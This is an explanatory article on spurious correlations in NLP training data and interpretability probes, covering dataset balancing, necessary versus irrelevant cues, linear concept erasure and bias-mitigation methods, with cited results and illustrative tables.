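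Weighting can't help when a feature occurs with only one label. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) finds that "nobody is" and "nobody has" occur only in contradictions in its data, so it uses new examples written by a language model.

### Stronger models and default assumptions

Schwartz and Stanovsky also describe an arms race. Dataset makers filter out examples that current models find easy, and larger models solve the remaining ones within a year or two. Accuracy rose from 47% to 93% on HellaSWAG and from 79% to 90% on WinoGrande. Schwartz and Stanovsky take this as a sign that stronger models exploit ever smaller correlations. That could explain the scores, but they would also rise if larger models had become better at the tasks themselves.

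Schwartz and Stanovsky also object that full balance would remove knowledge a model should have. People are usually happy when they receive a gift, and a reader assumes this unless the text suggests otherwise. A model trained on data without that correlation couldn't learn the default. Schwartz and Stanovsky make an exception for social stereotypes, which they don't want models to use as defaults.

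"On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing" recommends training models on more negation, sarcasm and metaphor instead of balancing datasets, and letting models decline to answer when the text is unclear. In one of its examples, a sentiment classifier was 99.99% confident that "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought" was positive, though the surprise could just as well have been unpleasant.

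The objection about lost knowledge is much weaker in interpretability, because balancing 1,000 prompts for a probe doesn't change what the model has learned. But balancing can still remove part of the concept from the comparison. To judge whether it does, the researcher has to know why the cue and the label are related.

### Uninformative features can still matter

*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) distinguishes two properties. A feature is uninformative if knowing its value doesn't help predict the label. The label is invariant to a feature if changing only that feature leaves the correct label the same. Researchers can check informativeness by counting, but checking invariance requires knowing what the texts mean.

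Suppose 80% of pizza reviews and 20% of sushi reviews are positive. The word "pizza" then helps predict sentiment, but replacing it with "sushi" in "the pizza was delicious" doesn't change the sentiment. A model that relies on this correlation would do worse on reviews from a town that prefers sushi.

The four texts about "good" and "bad" show the opposite case. "Not" by itself doesn't predict the label there, but replacing "very" with "not" always reverses the label. In a balance table, "not" would have an SMD of zero, even though it affects the meaning of every text that contains it.

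Eisenstein also shows why natural text is rarely balanced on every word. Suppose 90% of positive reviews say "was delicious" and 10% say "wasn't disappointing", while 90% of negative reviews say "was disappointing" and 10% say "wasn't delicious". "Wasn't" is uninformative because it appears in 10% of each class, but "delicious" appears in 90% of positive reviews and 10% of negative ones. Both words would be uninformative only if half the reviews in each class used negation, which people don't do in practice. Eisenstein therefore recommends removing correlations between the label and features that can change without changing the label. Digits in reasoning prompts are such a feature, since adding a year to a logic puzzle doesn't change whether it requires reasoning.

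### When the cue belongs to the concept

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, call a cue irrelevant if changing it rarely changes the correct label, and necessary if changing it often does. A director's name in a film review is irrelevant. The "not" in "The differential will not grow" is necessary, because without it a reader can't tell whether the sentence contradicts its premise. A necessary cue still doesn't determine the label on its own.

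One study compared an irrelevant cue, "!!" at the end of a hypothesis, with a necessary one, the share of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise. It split examples by each cue, trained RoBERTa on one group with balanced labels, and tested it on the other. Accuracy differed little between texts with and without "!!". But models trained on examples with high word overlap did poorly on examples with low overlap, although overlap hadn't predicted the label in training. The high- and low-overlap groups require different knowledge. A high-overlap example might require knowing that "the whole week" means "the entire week", while a low-overlap example might require knowing that northern Canada is cold.

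Joshi and colleagues also found a problem with tests in which the cue and the concept conflict. RoBERTa-large scored 93.6% on MultiNLI pairs with high overlap but no entailment, and 56.2% on such pairs from HANS, a test set written to expose reliance on overlap. HANS uses constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, so unfamiliar grammar may explain part of the lower score. Counterexamples written to test a probe can have the same weakness.

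Negation provides most of the surface signal in TruthfulQA, but it is often necessary, since deleting "not" from a true answer tends to make it false. Researchers can keep the negations and add questions about misconceptions that are themselves denials. For example, the false answer to "Can lightning strike the same place twice?" is "No, never" and the true one is "Yes, it can". A probe that favors the true answer both when that answer is negated and when the false one is negated isn't simply detecting negation.

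Connectives such as "therefore" are harder to deal with, because writers use them when they draw a conclusion. Suppose a component's activation is exactly the number of conclusions in a text. The figures in this example are invented:

| | Reasoning texts | Other texts |
|---|---|---|
| With a connective | 400 texts, mean activation 3 | 50 texts, mean activation 2 |
| Without a connective | 100 texts, mean activation 1 | 450 texts, mean activation 0 |

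The class means are 2.6 and 0.2, a difference of 2.4, but the difference within each row is only 1. Matching on connectives therefore removes 58% of the effect, even though the component tracks only conclusions. If writers used exactly one connective per conclusion and none elsewhere, adjusting for the number of connectives would remove the effect entirely.

But a component that adds 2 for a connective and 1 for a reasoning text would have the same four means, and matching would then correctly remove the effect of the connective. The researcher can't tell from these averages which component they have found, but they can find out by editing a text. In "Ann is taller than Ben, and Ben is taller than Carl. Therefore, Ann is taller than Carl", deleting "therefore" leaves the conclusion in place. The activation should stay the same if the component counts conclusions and fall by 2 if it responds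 to connectives.

Without such a test, the researcher can claim only that the component responds to reasoning as people usually write it, not that it responds to reasoning regardless of wording. They should report both differences, 2.4 and 1. If matching had removed the difference entirely, the claim about reasoning would be unresolved, not refuted.

### Removing the cue from the activations

Researchers can also remove a cue from the model's activations instead of from the texts. Linear concept erasure changes the activations so that no linear classifier can predict the cue from them. This can work well for an irrelevant cue. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) removed information about language from embeddings of Swiss court case summaries. Searches for the same case in another language then improved in every comparison except one, where the score was already perfect.

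When the cue is correlated with the concept, erasure can remove part of the concept too. As Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, explain, these methods remove the direction given by the covariance between the activations and the cue. In the earlier model of a hidden state, h = c·u + s·v + noise, where c marks reasoning and s marks digits, this direction is

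Cov(h, s) = Var(s)·v + Cov(c, s)·u

If 80% of reasoning prompts and 10% of the others contain a digit, the direction is about 0.25v + 0.18u, so erasing it also removes some information about reasoning. The component along u becomes c − 0.71s, and the gap between the class means along u falls from 1 to about 0.5. If the researcher calculates the direction from prompts where digits are equally common in both classes, Cov(c, s) is zero and erasure removes only v.

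Holstege and colleagues' method, SPLICE, also preserves the covariance between the activations and a chosen label. But they prove that this makes no difference to a linear classifier retrained without regularization (a penalty on large weights), because any two methods that remove the same directions then lead to the same predictions. SPLICE can still help with a regularized probe, or when later layers of an unchanged model use the edited activations.

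*MANCE* (Avitan, 2026) still lists damage to correlated concepts as a main difficulty of erasure, and proposes keeping edited activations close to those that natural text produces.

### Amplifying the bias

Reif and Schwartz (*Fighting Bias with Bias*, 2023) argue that balancing hides subtle biases without eliminating them. They propose evaluating models the opposite way, by training only on examples that follow the dataset's patterns and testing on examples that break them. They tried three automatic ways to find these counterexamples. The one used in the table groups similar examples and selects those whose label is unusual for their group.

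| Dataset | Counterexamples, full training data | Counterexamples, biased training data |
|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 71.9% | 50.5% |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 73.5% | 31.3% |
| WANLI | 60.2% | 25.8% |
| ANLI | 44.3% | 12.3% |

The smaller amount of training data doesn't explain these drops, since training on random subsets of the same size lowered accuracy by at most 1.7 points. Accuracy also fell sharply on WANLI and ANLI, which were designed to contain fewer biased examples. Restoring 20% of the counterexamples recovered about half of the lost accuracy, but even restoring 70% didn't recover all of it. Some counterexamples may be ambiguous or mislabeled, which could explain the low scores after full training but not the further drop.

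Reif and Schwartz offer this as a way to evaluate models and don't recommend collecting biased data. It also works for probes, and Devbunova's standard probe was tested this way. If a probe trained on confounded data still follows the concept when the cue points the other way, that is strong evidence, because the probe could have relied on the cue instead. Failure is less informative, since another probe trained on better data may find the concept in the same activations.

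### Correcting for a known cue during training

Other methods keep the biased data but discourage the model from learning a known cue. Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023), in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, tested three of them on BERT:

- Reweighting gives less weight to examples that the cue alone would answer correctly.
- Product of experts combines the model's predictions with those of a cue-only model during training, so the main model gains little by learning the cue again.
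- Confidence regularization trains the model to be less confident on examples that contain the cue.

Each of six datasets contained two planted cues, and the correction targeted only one. Reweighting and product of experts nearly eliminated the model's reliance on that cue. The table shows the model's reliance on the other, hidden cue. A value of 0.5 means the cue has no influence, and 1 means the model always follows it.

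| Task | No correction | Reweighting | Product of experts | Confidence regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing two numbers | 0.534 | 0.590 | 0.603 | 0.587 |
| Comparing two sums | 0.606 | 0.904 | 0.627 | 0.563 |
| Divisibility | 0.687 | 0.995 | 0.992 | 0.760 |
| Synonyms and antonyms | 0.750 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.825 |
| Logic | 0.637 | 0.904 | 0.746 | 0.627 |
| Common sense | 0.727 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.652 |

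Reweighting and product of experts increased reliance on the hidden cue in all six tasks, while confidence regularization increased it in three and reduced it in the other three.

In a second experiment, Ravichander and colleagues planted only the known cue. Two of the correction methods raised accuracy on the easiest number task from 86.7% to about 95%. Accuracy stayed near 50% on divisibility and common sense, since removing a shortcut doesn't help a model that can't learn the task.

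Researchers can use these corrections to train a probe, but not to retrain the model they want to interpret, because they would then be studying a different model. A probe corrected for digits could start relying on the word "therefore" instead, so it needs testing on cues that the correction didn't target.

### Reporting results for each cue

Reporting results separately for each cue is the easiest method to apply to interpretability, because it requires no retraining. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes two kinds of test that are useful here. An invariance test changes something that shouldn't affect the label, and a sensitivity test makes the smallest change that should reverse it.

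For an irrelevant cue, researchers can report how much a probe's score changes when they add or remove it. Adding "They met in 2019" to a logic puzzle should have almost no effect on a reasoning probe. For a cue that belongs to the concept, they can report the four combinations of cue and concept, as in the table for connectives, with the number of texts in each. The estimate for the 50 other texts with a connective would be the least certain.

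Some cues, such as "not", need to be tested both where they change a sentence's truth and where they don't. Changing "Paris is in France" to "Paris is not in France" should lower a truth probe's score, while changing it to "It is not false that Paris is in France" should leave the score about the same. Averaging over all sentences with "not" could hide a failure on either test.
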